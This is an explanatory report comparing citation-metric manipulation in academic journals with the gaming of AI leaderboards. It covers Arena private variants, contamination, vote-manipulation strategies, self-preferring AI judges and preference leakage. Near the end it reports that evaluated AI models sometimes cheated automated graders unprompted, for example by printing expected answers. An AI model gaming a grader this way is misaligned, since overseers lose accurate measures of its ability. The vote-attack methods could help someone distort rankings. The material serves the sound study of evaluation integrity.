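Most of the papers that cited Agha's guidelines appeared in journals he had founded. In 2024 his work was cited by 1,509 of the 1,568 papers in the International Journal of Surgery Case Reports, and by 573 of 1,207 in Annals of Medicine and Surgery. The self-citation test doesn't count these journals' citations to the flagship, because they are separate journals, and the stacking test is applied to one donor journal at a time. If two sister journals had each supplied 400 of the 1,185 citations, each would account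 for less than 8% of the flagship's numerator, under half of the 17% for which Chemical Methodologies lost its impact factor.

A person reading the author instructions could have spotted the problem in a few minutes. Clarivate's quality criteria allow its editors to act on such evidence, but they have more than 20,000 journals to watch, and Clarivate published the impact factor of 15.3 in 2023 without suppressing it. Retraction Watch published its investigation on 12 March 2026. On 19 March, Clarivate put on hold all six journals in the group that had impact factors.

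Clarivate declined to tell Retraction Watch what prompted the hold. Its website refers to concerns about the quality of the journals' content, so citations may be only part of the reason. One anaesthesiologist had already questioned more than a dozen papers in the case reports journal. But the article probably played some part, since it and the hold were only a week apart.

The citation rule can be defended, since reporting guidelines are among the most cited papers in many disciplines and authors who use one can reasonably credit it. Mario Malički, a specialist in research rigour at Stanford, supported broad citation requirements and pointed out that anyone compiling a ranking could exclude such citations. He also thought it very likely that some journals gain prestige from these requirements. Wolters Kluwer, the Dutch company that bought the group in 2022, said the journals had asked authors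 to cite every guideline they used, whoever wrote it. Agha did not respond to requests for comment.

By April, Wolters Kluwer had dropped the requirement. Meho called this a step in the right direction but told Retraction Watch that the effect on impact factors "will not reverse quickly or easily". Existing citations stay in the record, and the impact factors published for earlier years still stand. Some of the benefit had also shifted to Premier Science, Agha's own company, which has published his guidelines since 2024. One of them, on the use of AI, has roughly 2,300 citations on Google Scholar, almost all from the surgery journals.

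When Retraction Watch reported the hold that spring, Clarivate was still evaluating the journals, and the site had published no decision by late November. Most holds end in de-listing, so these journals will probably be de-listed too. If they are, the penalty will come at least three years after the impact factor that most warranted it.

### Citation groups that Clarivate's tests miss

Researchers have tried to find such groups by examining the whole network of journals at once. The best-known attempt is CIDRE, an algorithm that Kojaku, Livan and Masuda presented in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* (2020). It first estimates how many citations each journal would normally give every other, based on how much the two journals cite and are cited overall and which research communities they belong to. Two large chemistry journals, for example, should exchange many citations,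 while a small chemistry journal and a law review should exchange hardly any.

CIDRE then marks the citations from journal A to journal B as excessive if they meet two conditions. More than half of them must go to papers published in the two years that count for B's impact factor, and the number going to those papers must be too far above the estimate to be plausibly due to chance, as 60 citations would be against an estimate of 20. Because the algorithm tests so many pairs of journals that some would look odd by luck alone, it corrects for the number of tests.

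Next, every journal in a candidate group receives two scores:

$$\text{donor score} = \frac{\text{excessive citations it gives within the group}}{\text{all citations it gives}}$$

$$\text{recipient score} = \frac{\text{excessive citations it gets within the group}}{\text{all citations it gets}}$$

The algorithm removes a journal from the group if both its donor score and its recipient score are below 0.15. Each removal changes the scores of the remaining journals, so the algorithm repeats the step until there are no more journals to remove. For example, a journal that receives 400 citations, 80 of them excessive and from within the group, has a recipient score of 0.20 and stays. If the algorithm then removes the donor of 40 of those 80 citations, the score falls to 0.10, and the journal is removed too unless its donor score is at least 0.15. The result is a set of connected journals, provided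 they exchanged at least 50 citations among themselves.

This method improves on a test of single pairs because it adds up the shares from several modest donors. A recipient that gets 6% of its citations from each of three donors scores 0.18 and stays in the group, although no single donor stands out.

CIDRE found a majority of the groups that had been suspended from the JCR. It also found groups that had not been suspended, whose members raised their impact factors by between 17% and 130% through citations within the group. A gain of 17% means that about 15% of a journal's counted citations came from the group, and a gain of 130% means about 57%. Chemical Methodologies lost its impact factor over a gain of about 20%, so some of the unsuspended groups had gained as much as journals that Clarivate punishes, or several times more.

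That does not make them all cartels. A group's citations to itself include honest ones, and *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* warns against using the algorithm for automated decisions or in place of expert judgement. The estimate of normal citation also involves a random element, so two runs on the same data can divide the journals into communities differently. For this reason, *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?* (2026), an audit comparing CIDRE with Clarivate's suppressions from 2015 to 2023, fitted the main network seven times and ran the algorithm on every version. An enforcer would need to do something similar, because a publisher could fairly object to a penalty that depended on the random seed.

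The audit also counts a Clarivate group as detected if at least two of its journals appear in a CIDRE group and make up at least half of that group. This rule is sensible for research, but the matching CIDRE group can include journals that Clarivate never suppressed.

Individual authors can also trade citations among themselves. *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals* (Spanakis, Alexandrou and Spinellis, 2026) used public citation records from 2020 to 2024 to compare authors who publish mostly in low-impact journals with authors who publish mostly in high-impact ones. It ranked journals within five broad subject areas by Eigenfactor, a measure that ignores a journal's self-citations and gives more weight to citations from influential journals. It then paired authors from the bottom quarter of journals with authors from the top quarter who worked in the same area and had similar productivity,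 which gave 9,431 pairs.

Authors in low-impact journals cited their co-authors 6.7 times as often as the comparison group did, and had 4.7 times the rate of mutual citation. The rates were still tiny. Citations to co-authors averaged 0.4% in low-impact journals and 0.06% in the comparison group, so most authors in low-impact journals were doing nothing remarkable.

To find the exceptions, the researchers looked for authors who were flagged by a general anomaly detector and also scored extremely high on a combined measure of how closed their citation circle was. This left 277 authors, 93.5% of them from the low-impact side. The largest connected group had 23 members. Its citations ran mostly from authors at the edge to a central author, in bursts that peaked in 2021 and 2024.

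The 93.5% is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers set the threshold by reference to authors in high-impact journals. Authors in the other group have more closed circles on average, so they were bound to cross it more often. The figure also does not show how many of the 277 were manipulating citations. The ten highest scorers had published between four and 14 papers each, mostly in small regional journals on subjects such as Korean soil science, where a few colleagues may be the only people working on a question. Spanakis and colleagues say that the patterns do not prove misconduct and that telling a cartel from a very specialised research group remains a matter of probability.

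Clarivate could do little about most of these authors, because many of the journals involved are not in the major indexes and have no impact factor to suppress.

### Disputed suppressions

The strongest complaints that Clarivate punishes innocent journals have also come from specialist fields. The best-known case is Zootaxa, a very large journal that publishes descriptions and classifications of animals, which Clarivate suppressed in June 2020 for self-citation. Taxonomists have to cite earlier descriptions of related species, and so many of those had appeared in Zootaxa that its authors could hardly avoid citing it.

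The decision alarmed people outside the journal. *Are publications on zoological taxonomy under attack?*, a response by taxonomists, pointed out that many countries judged university research solely by journal metrics. A zoologist in such a country could lose credit for a good paper.

The International Journal of Systematic and Evolutionary Microbiology was also on the list. Its high self-citation was even easier to explain, because the journal has an official role in naming bacteria. A new name becomes valid only when the journal publishes or lists it.

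Clarivate reinstated both journals within weeks. Retraction Watch reported that the reversal followed pushback from taxonomists, but Clarivate's editor in chief wrote in a guest post there that a successful appeal is never a "negotiation" or a response to pleas from the community. She said the publishers had supplied data and context that explained the citations, and accepted that an unusual level of self-citation can sometimes serve a genuine scholarly purpose.

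Both accounts may be true, since the protests could have encouraged the publishers to assemble the data. Clarivate overturned two of 33 decisions, or 6%, in a year when it was using a new test. The journals got their impact factors back in September, quickly enough that the harm was fairly small, but the correction required a publisher with the means to prepare a technical appeal.

The same argument doesn't always succeed. The Embassy of Good Science's *Major indexing service rejects appeals by two suppressed journals*, an entry on a research ethics site, describes a journal that denied intending to inflate its impact factor and blamed its niche subject, which had few other journals to cite. Clarivate rejected its appeal. It is hard to tell from outside whether the journal had a weaker case than Zootaxa or just presented it less well.

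Small fields have a similar problem with stacking. After Clarivate suppressed three journals in the history of economics, The Scholarly Kitchen's *Tipping the scales* (2018) asked whether the rule was biased against small fields. The arithmetic suggests it can be. The same survey article, citing 40 recent papers from one journal, would supply 20% of that journal's counted citations if it had 200, but less than 1% if it had 5,000.

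A journal can also look suspicious because its subject is unusual. Climate Change Economics lost its impact factor in 2024 because Clarivate thought its citations from Environmental Science and Pollution Research were odd for an economics journal. Mendelsohn replied that economists who study climate change ought to be in contact with natural scientists. Clarivate's general answer to that year's complaints, that it accused nobody of wrongdoing, did not address his argument that the citations were normal for his subject.

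Donors have a different grievance. Elsevier said in 2024 that Resources Policy had lost its impact factor over citations to two small journals that made up 0.6% of its outgoing references. Even such a small share can greatly raise the recipients' impact factors. If a journal's articles contain 50,000 references in a year, 0.6% is 300. Split evenly between two journals with 100 citable items each, those citations would add 1.5 points to each journal's impact factor.

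The issue came up again in 2025 with Applied Organometallic Chemistry, which had supplied citations to Chemical Methodologies. Wiley, which publishes Applied Organometallic Chemistry, said it had found no integrity issues. The publisher of Chemical Methodologies said the two journals overlapped in subject, attributed the citations to recent advances in the field, and denied any ties to Wiley or its journal.

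Clarivate replies, in the note published with its list, that an excessive concentration of citations distorts the rankings and that suppression is a matter of fairness to all journals. The published numbers support the first claim. Shared interests alone would not explain why 87% of the donor journal's citations went to the two years that count toward the impact factor, although a burst of new work in the field could.

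Alexander Magazinov, who investigates suspect papers, challenged Wiley's statement in a comment under Retraction Watch's story. He said he had written to the journal in June 2024 about six articles that, by his count, contained at least 809 citations to one researcher, an average of almost 135 per article. If he is right, the journal had a citation problem that Wiley's inquiry should have taken seriously. But that problem would be separate from the one for which Clarivate suppressed the journal, and it would not settle whether the editors had meant to help Chemical Methodologies.

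### The suspension of mathematics

Clarivate's one other response came in 2023, when it stopped naming anyone in mathematics on its annual Highly Cited Researchers list. The list names scientists with many papers in the top 1% by citations for their field and year, and universities advertise how many of them they employ.

Mathematics was easy to distort because mathematicians publish relatively few papers, so a modest number of coordinated citations can push an article into the top 1%. Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers* (2025) quotes David Pendlebury, head of research analysis at Clarivate's Institute for Scientific Information, as saying that one topic had come to dominate the whole field and that this "had all the markings of people gaming". In other fields, Clarivate removed the people it suspected, but it decided that it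 could not produce a sound list for mathematics at all and left the field out for two years.

Leaving every mathematician off the list meant that nobody had to defend their reputation against an accusation, but those who had earned a place lost it along with those who had not. That may be tolerable for a list of honours. Withholding the impact factor of every mathematics journal for two years would do far more damage, because hiring committees and libraries rely on those figures for routine decisions.

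Mathematics returned to Clarivate's list of highly cited researchers in November 2025, with 65 names. By then Clarivate was applying its filters to all fields, whereas it had previously applied some of them by hand to particular disciplines or regions. The filters exclude people with abnormal levels of self-citation or citation within a group, papers retracted over integrity concerns, or an implausibly large output. Clarivate also stopped counting highly cited papers by researchers it had excluded the year before, so that those papers could no longer help their co-authors qualify.

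Across all fields, the number of people excluded over integrity concerns rose from 500 in 2022 to 2,400 in 2025. As with journal suppressions, the rise reflects stricter checks as well as any change in the amount of gaming. The filters changed who was honoured, with about 60% of the previous year's researchers keeping their places, compared with the usual 70%.

For mathematics, Clarivate also asked Domingo Docampo, a mathematician at the University of Vigo in Spain, to check its nominees with a separate algorithm he had developed with colleagues. The algorithm rates citations by the quality of the work they come from, and its results agreed with Clarivate's. That is more outside scrutiny than the company usually reports for its journal suppressions. However, Docampo checked only the people Clarivate had already chosen, so he could have found someone wrongly included but not a mathematician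 whom the filters had wrongly left out.

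## How are AI leaderboards gamed, and what resembles a citation cartel?

A journal can raise its impact factor only if somebody adds citations, and those citations stay on the public record. An AI developer can often raise a model's score without help, by privately testing many versions or by training on the test questions. Other methods depend on voters, AI models that act as judges, or the organisation that writes the test. Some of these resemble the self-citation and stacking that Clarivate penalises.

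### Choosing the best of many private variants

Shortly before a release, a developer usually has several candidate versions of a model that differ in their final stage of training. Arena lets developers enter unreleased versions under anonymous labels, and visitors vote on them as they would on any other model. A developer can enter many versions, compare their scores and release only the best. Journals have no equivalent practice, which would require a publisher to run 27 versions of a journal side by side and report only the highest impact factor.

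*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta had 27 private variants on Arena in early 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Meta then made one model public, which took second place. Google had ten private variants in the same period and the start-up Reka had one, but the study found none from academic laboratories. Its researchers, most of whom worked at Cohere, a rival developer, combined records of 2 million battles (Arena's term for its comparisons) covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To identify who made the anonymous models, they started battles of their own and asked the models. Many answered that they were Llama, trained by Meta.

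The researchers concluded that only a few favoured developers knew they could do this. LMArena denied it in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere itself evaluate nine unreleased models. Even under equal rules, a company that can afford to train 27 variants benefits more from private testing than a university group with one.

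### How much the best variant gains

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives it as about 100 points from testing ten variants in a summary box, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text and an appendix. LMArena replied that the figure came from a simulation whose variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A model rated 100 points above its opponent would win 64% of the votes, and one rated 11 points above would win 52%.

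Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the variants. Suppose the scores of $N$ variants scatter around the same average with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The developer's expected gain from picking the highest score is then:

$$\text{expected gain} = c_N \times \sigma, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{real}}^2}$$

The multiplier $c_N$ grows slowly, from about 1.5 for ten variants to about 2.0 for 27, so the answer depends mainly on $\sigma$, which has two parts. The first is noise, which gives two identical models slightly different scores because different visitors judge them on different questions. It shrinks as votes accumulate, and after 3,000 votes its standard deviation is about 6.3 points. The second is real differences in how much voters like each variant, which extra votes don't remove.

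The table shows the expected gain after 3,000 votes per variant, first for identical variants and then for variants whose real ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, an example value from *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

| Variants tested | Multiplier | Gain if variants are identical | Gain if they really differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points | 12 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points | 32 points |
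| 27 | 2.00 | 13 points | 42 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 points | 47 points |

LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 tests is close to the 14 in the table because the company simulated identical models. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the original simulation mixed up luck with the choice of a better variant, and argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

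The larger figures require variants whose scores differ a great deal. Ten variants would yield a gain of 100 points only if $\sigma$ were about 65, which means two random variants would differ by 73 points on average. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a $\sigma$ of about 27 and an average difference of 30 points, which is easier to believe. Two versions of Aya Vision 32B that the Cohere team entered on the real site scored 1097 and 1059, 38 points apart, with nine other models between them. This is only one pair, however, and the team picked it to show the extremes.

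The team also entered two identical copies of a smaller model, which scored 1069 and 1052. LMArena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was noise. Still, four other models ranked between the two copies.

Fresh votes gradually remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, though even a temporary gain is useful in the week of a launch. A developer that picks the best of 27 identical variants starts with a bonus of about 13 points. If the votes from private testing still count, another 3,000 votes cut the bonus to about six points, and 27,000 cut it to about one. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the bonus disappears at once if the operator discards the earlier votes and starts again.

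In the table's last column, about 38 of the 42 points for 27 variants come from real differences in popularity with voters, which last, and only four come from luck. The scores alone don't show whether the chosen variant is more useful or only better at pleasing Arena's visitors. If it is more useful, the leaderboard has helped the developer and the public. Otherwise, the developer has optimised for the ranking, and may even release a different version from the one it listed, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick.

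### Entering several copies in public

A developer can exploit noise without private testing. Hays and colleagues studied developers openly entering several identical copies of one model. They compare each copy to a lottery ticket, because it collects its own votes and chance affects its score separately. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies instead, it has five of the 14 entries and its chance rises to 36%.

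To estimate the effect on Arena, they treated the ratings published on 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths and simulated new votes. Some models rose seven or more places with one extra copy. The gains were larger on specialised leaderboards, such as the one for programming, where pairs of models had been compared 30 times or fewer on average.

A small gain in points can move a model up several places because the ratings are close together. Hays and colleagues note that the top model would beat the model in twentieth place in only 58% of votes. That is a gap of about 56 points, or three per place, so a lucky gain of 13 points would move a model up roughly four places.

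An operator could easily forbid identical copies, but a developer could still submit nearly identical versions from the same training run. Hays and colleagues therefore propose that each developer rank its own models before seeing their scores, and that no model score higher than one its developer ranked above it.

### Training on the test

The simplest way to raise a score on a fixed test is to train the model on the questions and answers. A language model learns by predicting text, so it may recall an answer instead of working it out if the question and answer appear together in its training data, especially if they appear many times. This contamination can happen by accident, because people post and discuss test questions online. A developer can also do it deliberately, and is harder to catch if it rewords or translates the questions first.

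How much a model gains from contamination depends on how many of the leaked questions it would have answered correctly anyway. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a 1,000-question test and then memorises the answers to 100 questions chosen at random. It would have solved about 60 of those, so it gains about 40 correct answers and its score rises from 60% to about 64%. A weaker model gains more from the same leak. Contamination resembles seeing an exam paper in advance, and has no counterpart among citation practices.

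A developer can train on the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask, even though Arena has no answer key to leak. A developer that hosts its own model receives every question Arena sends to that model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google received 19.2% of all Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of the battles in the researchers' sample, whereas Reka's highest share was 3.3%. LMArena said it shows visitors the best models more often, whoever made them, to make the site more pleasant.

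Testing private variants gives a developer data as well as scores. When the Cohere team went from one variant to three, its share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Those questions can help a developer prepare for future ones because visitors often repeat each other's questions, within a month and from one month to the next.

To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three versions of a model on the same amount of data, with 0%, 30% and 70% of it from Arena. They tested each version on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style questions, with an AI model judging the answers. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%, a relative gain of 112%. The Arena data did not improve results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, where the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

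LMArena objected that Arena-Hard involves no human votes and so doesn't measure a gain on Arena. The researchers note that Arena-Hard's results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation is for existing models and might not hold for a model trained specially for Arena-style questions. The experiment is good evidence that such training can raise a score without improving general ability, but it doesn't show how many Arena points the training would add.

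Training a model on Arena's questions somewhat resembles the two-year cycle of guidelines at the International Journal of Surgery. Both the model and the guidelines may be useful and still be fitted closely to the measure.

### Manipulating the votes

Anyone who can cast enough votes for one model on Arena can raise its rating. If a model has won half of its 10,000 votes against equally rated opponents, about 200 extra votes in its favour would raise its win rate to 51%. That would add about seven rating points, which can matter at the top of the ranking.

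Arena hides the models' names, so a manipulator first has to work out which model wrote which answer, but this is easier than it sounds. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and several universities, describes an attack on an offline copy of Arena that had no protection against automated voting. About a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking. The researchers then worked with Arena's staff on defences, including logins and tests to block bots, which they say make an attack considerably more expensive.

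A manipulator can raise a model's rank without voting in any battle that includes it. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated several strategies on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models in *Leaderboard Hacking*. Ratings are relative, so a vote against a close rival helps the favoured model whoever the rival's opponent is. Voting against close rivals raised models by as much as 20 places with up to 10,000 added votes. Moving up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes.

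Another strategy is to enter additional models. According to Fleisig and colleagues, this works because the Bradley–Terry method in effect ranks models by the Borda count, an election rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. Suppose 100 voters split evenly between models A and B, so that each has 50 points. Someone then enters model C, which is similar to A but slightly worse. The 50 voters who prefer A rank the models A, C, B, and the 50 who prefer B rank them B, A, C. Model A now has 150 points and model B has 100, although no voter has changed their mind about A and B.

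In the simulations, adding ten copies of a well-chosen model lifted one model from 19th place to fourth, but most models gained between one and seven places. A manipulator could also ask questions only in areas where the favoured model does well, such as a particular language. Fleisig and colleagues raised a model by up to 45 places by combining the strategies.

These figures show what is possible in principle on an old set of votes with no defences. The added votes were a large fraction of the total, and models near the top were harder to move. An unusual pattern is also not necessarily manipulation. For example, a chatbot that is popular in Korea may attract many questions in Korean from people who sincerely prefer it.

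Organised voting resembles a citation cartel in the loose sense, since a group gives support that the recipient has not earned. But Arena cannot penalise voters the way Clarivate can penalise a donor journal, by withholding its impact factor, because voters have no score of their own.

### AI judges that favour their own answers

Tests without an answer key are slow for people to grade, so operators often use an AI model as the judge. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 both work this way. The judge's developer may also have models on the leaderboard, and the judge may score those models more favourably.

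An AI judge may rate its own answers highly because they are the best, so a high rating alone doesn't prove bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, therefore compares each judge's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, which suggests that a judge mostly responds to a style like its own, whether or not the answer's author is named.

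One explanation for self-preference is that judges favour text they find predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests this on judges that mark answers against a list of specific criteria. If predictability were the whole explanation, the bias should disappear when a judge's own answers are compared with equally predictable answers from other models. Among the most predictable answers, the measure of self-preference, which is 1 when there is no bias, was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. It was 1.03 on HealthBench, a medical test, so predictability may account for nearly all of the bias there.

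The size of the bias varies between judges. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied models that judge image descriptions, found some self-preference in every judge, but relatively little in OpenAI's GPT-4o. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test that uses several leading models as judges, found no strong sign that they were more lenient towards models from their own family. Its main results come from a weighted panel of judges, so one judge's bias affects them less than it would affect a leaderboard with a single judge.

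A model judging its own answers is the closest match to journal self-citation. In both cases a participant helps to produce its own score, and some of that support may be deserved. Clarivate can recalculate an impact factor without self-citations, and a leaderboard operator can similarly leave out a judge's verdicts on its own answers and see how far the ranking changes. However, editors can press authors to cite their journal, whereas a developer doesn't normally choose a leaderboard's judge. If the operator picks a biased judge, the judge's developer may benefit without having done anything.

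### AI judges that favour related models

Leaving out a judge's verdicts on itself does not remove the bias if the judge also favours related models. Developers often train models on answers written by a stronger model, and these models, known as students, pick up some of its style. If the stronger model later acts as a judge, it may prefer its students. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this effect.

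They gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3, and trained separate copies of the same small model on each set of answers. The students then competed in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, with the two models that had taught them as judges. Let $W_{\text{own}}$ be a student's win rate according to its own teacher, and $W_{\text{other}}$ its win rate according to the other teacher. The bias in its favour is:

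$$\text{bias} = \frac{W_{\text{own}} - \bar{W}}{\bar{W}}, \qquad \bar{W} = \frac{W_{\text{own}} + W_{\text{other}}}{2}$$

The preference leakage score is the average of this figure for the two students. Both judges evaluate the same answers, so the score does not depend on one student being better. The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, with the small model Mistral 7B as the student. If both judges were equally biased, each would pick its own student about 62% of the time.

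The effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, perhaps because the two judges rate answers similarly. Where it occurred, it grew with the share of the training data that came from the judge, with no threshold below which it disappeared.

Li and colleagues then changed the relationship between the judge and the model that had written the training data.

| Writer of the student's training data | Average preference leakage score |
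|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model that had been trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge, such as GPT-4o when GPT-4 Turbo is the judge | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative, such as GPT-4o when GPT-3.5 Turbo is the judge | 2.8% |

The second row is the most troubling for an operator. The student was trained only on answers from a model that had itself learned from the judge's answers, yet the bias was almost as strong. Developers seldom disclose all their training data, so an operator may have no way to trace such a link. The judges could recognise their students' answers no better than by guessing. However, a small program trained to match answers to the right student succeeded 82% of the time, so the answers did carry recognisable traces of the students' teachers.

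The evidence from real leaderboards is much thinner. Li and colleagues compared rankings on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 was the judge, with those on Arena, which uses human votes. Three Vicuna models, which they class as GPT-4's students, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than on Arena. GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher. Differences this small in four models could easily have other causes.

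Newer studies have looked for favouritism within families of models, with mixed results. In the study of image descriptions, nine of the 12 scores that related models based on Alibaba's Qwen gave each other showed a positive bias. This is weak evidence on its own, because nine or more would be positive about 7% of the time if positive and negative results were equally likely. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, judges favoured their family's answers about as much as their own, but the family figure included each judge's verdicts on its own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) excludes such verdicts and warns that a family's better answers can still look like bias in a simple comparison.

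Preference leakage is the closest parallel to citation stacking. The judge model acts as the donor, and the recipient is a model trained on its answers. This support does not show up as self-preference, and it can even help a rival company's model. Unlike two editors who arrange to cite each other, the judge's developer need not know about it, and another developer can gain an advantage simply by using the most popular source of training data. A developer that chose its training data because it knew which model would be the judge would be gaming the test, but its scores would look the same as if it had gained the advantage by accident.

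### Influence over the test

A developer may also be involved in creating the test. The best-known dispute concerns FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The problems were unpublished, which press coverage presented as a safeguard against training on them. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that this became public only on the day of the o3 announcement.

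Epoch AI later set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but could not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Rival developers therefore had no right to the same access.

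Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied on the discussion site LessWrong to a complaint in the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. He said that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming its funder earlier and that "we should have negotiated harder". Epoch also admitted that it could have told the contributors that an AI company was paying, without naming the company.

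OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1. The short time between the benchmark's creation and the announcement makes the denial more plausible, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But even without training on them, a developer with access can see what kinds of problem the test contains, measure its progress in private and announce a result when the score looks good. The 50-problem set gives only partial protection against this, because OpenAI was to receive the questions and could have had its own mathematicians solve them.

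Elsevier has a similar conflict of interest, since it owns both Scopus and many of the journals that Scopus covers. Both conflicts give outsiders less reason to trust the scores, and the secrecy at FrontierMath made that worse, but neither proves that anyone distorted a score.

### Models that exploit the grader

Some tests give a model a computer task, such as repairing a program, and check the result automatically. A model may pass the check without doing the task, for example by writing a program that prints the expected answers. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it had tested for such behaviour sometimes tried to cheat, although nobody had prompted it to.

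This can raise a score without the developer intending it, and the developer may not find out until someone reads the record of the test. Citation manipulation has no equivalent, because it is always carried out by a journal's editors, authors or publisher. A leaderboard operator that punished only deliberate gaming could not penalise the developer in such cases. Clarivate's approach of correcting a misleading number without judging motive fits them better.

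### Is there a leaderboard cartel?

There is no documented case of competing AI developers agreeing to raise each other's scores. Research on vote manipulation consists of simulations and security tests, and studies of AI judges have found biased models but no sign of a deal between companies.

Developers also have less to gain from such a deal than journals do. If two editors trade 100 citations, both impact factors rise and neither journal gives anything up. When two developers' models meet on Arena, a vote for one counts against the other. The developers could still ask their supporters to vote for both models against everyone else's, or share leaked questions from a fixed test, but each would be helping a competitor up the ranking. Such an agreement is still possible, and it could be hard to spot from outside because Arena's voters are anonymous, while every citation names its source.

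| Way of raising a score | Closest citation practice | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of many private variants | None | – |
| Training on test questions | None | – |
| Training on a leaderboard's data | Timing papers to suit the impact factor | Loose |
| Coordinated or automated votes | Citation cartel | Partial: voters have no score of their own |
| AI judge favours its own answers | Journal self-citation | Close, but the operator chooses the judge |
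| AI judge favours related models | Citation stacking | Close in pattern, but needs no agreement |
| Funding a test or seeing it early | A publisher owning a citation database | Partial: a conflict of interest in both |
| Model exploits the grader unprompted | None | – |

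## What penalties have benchmark operators imposed?

Operators of AI benchmarks have seldom punished developers for gaming. They have usually corrected the score, attached a warning to it, or removed the model until they could test it again. In 2015 the organisers of an image-recognition contest banned a company for a year, the closest match to the suppression of a journal. The best-known recent case, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, ended without a formal penalty, but Arena wrote stricter rules in response.

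### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open-weight model on 5 April 2025. Its announcement cited an Arena score of 1417, which put Maverick in second place, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site beforehand, but the immediate dispute arose because the model in second place was not the one Meta had released.

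Meta had disclosed in its own documentation that it entered an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, "optimized for conversationality", so nobody had to analyse votes to discover this. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers noticed the disclosure in the fine print. Testers were already suspicious because Maverick performed quite differently on other platforms than on Arena, even when they set it up as Meta recommended, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported.

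Meta may not have broken a rule. The Verge wrote that the entry was not explicitly against LMArena's rules, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* also reported that nothing specifically forbade customised versions. Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name on the site, but readers could not tell from that label that the downloadable model was different.

LMArena may have been partly at fault too, since it decides which models to list. *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an archived version of its rules, limits the public leaderboard to models that the public can use, whether by downloading them, through a programming interface or in a service such as ChatGPT. The archived text includes changes from June and July 2025, so it may differ from the rules that applied in April. If the limit was already in force, the experimental Maverick did not belong on the leaderboard.

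Two days after the release, LMArena said that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could judge for themselves, and said it would test the public version and update its rules. It did not announce any penalty for Meta.

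The published battles showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Arena could already adjust its ranking for length and formatting, and that adjustment moved the experimental Maverick from second place to fifth. The public version ranked 32nd on the leaderboard by 12 April, according to an update to The Decoder's article.

A fall of 30 places may overstate the difference in quality, because neighbouring models often had very similar scores. The Decoder pointed out that some older models ranked above popular ones from Anthropic. Still, adjusting for style lowered the experimental version by only three places, so its special tuning probably changed more than the length and layout of its answers. A warmer tone, for example, could win votes without making an answer longer.

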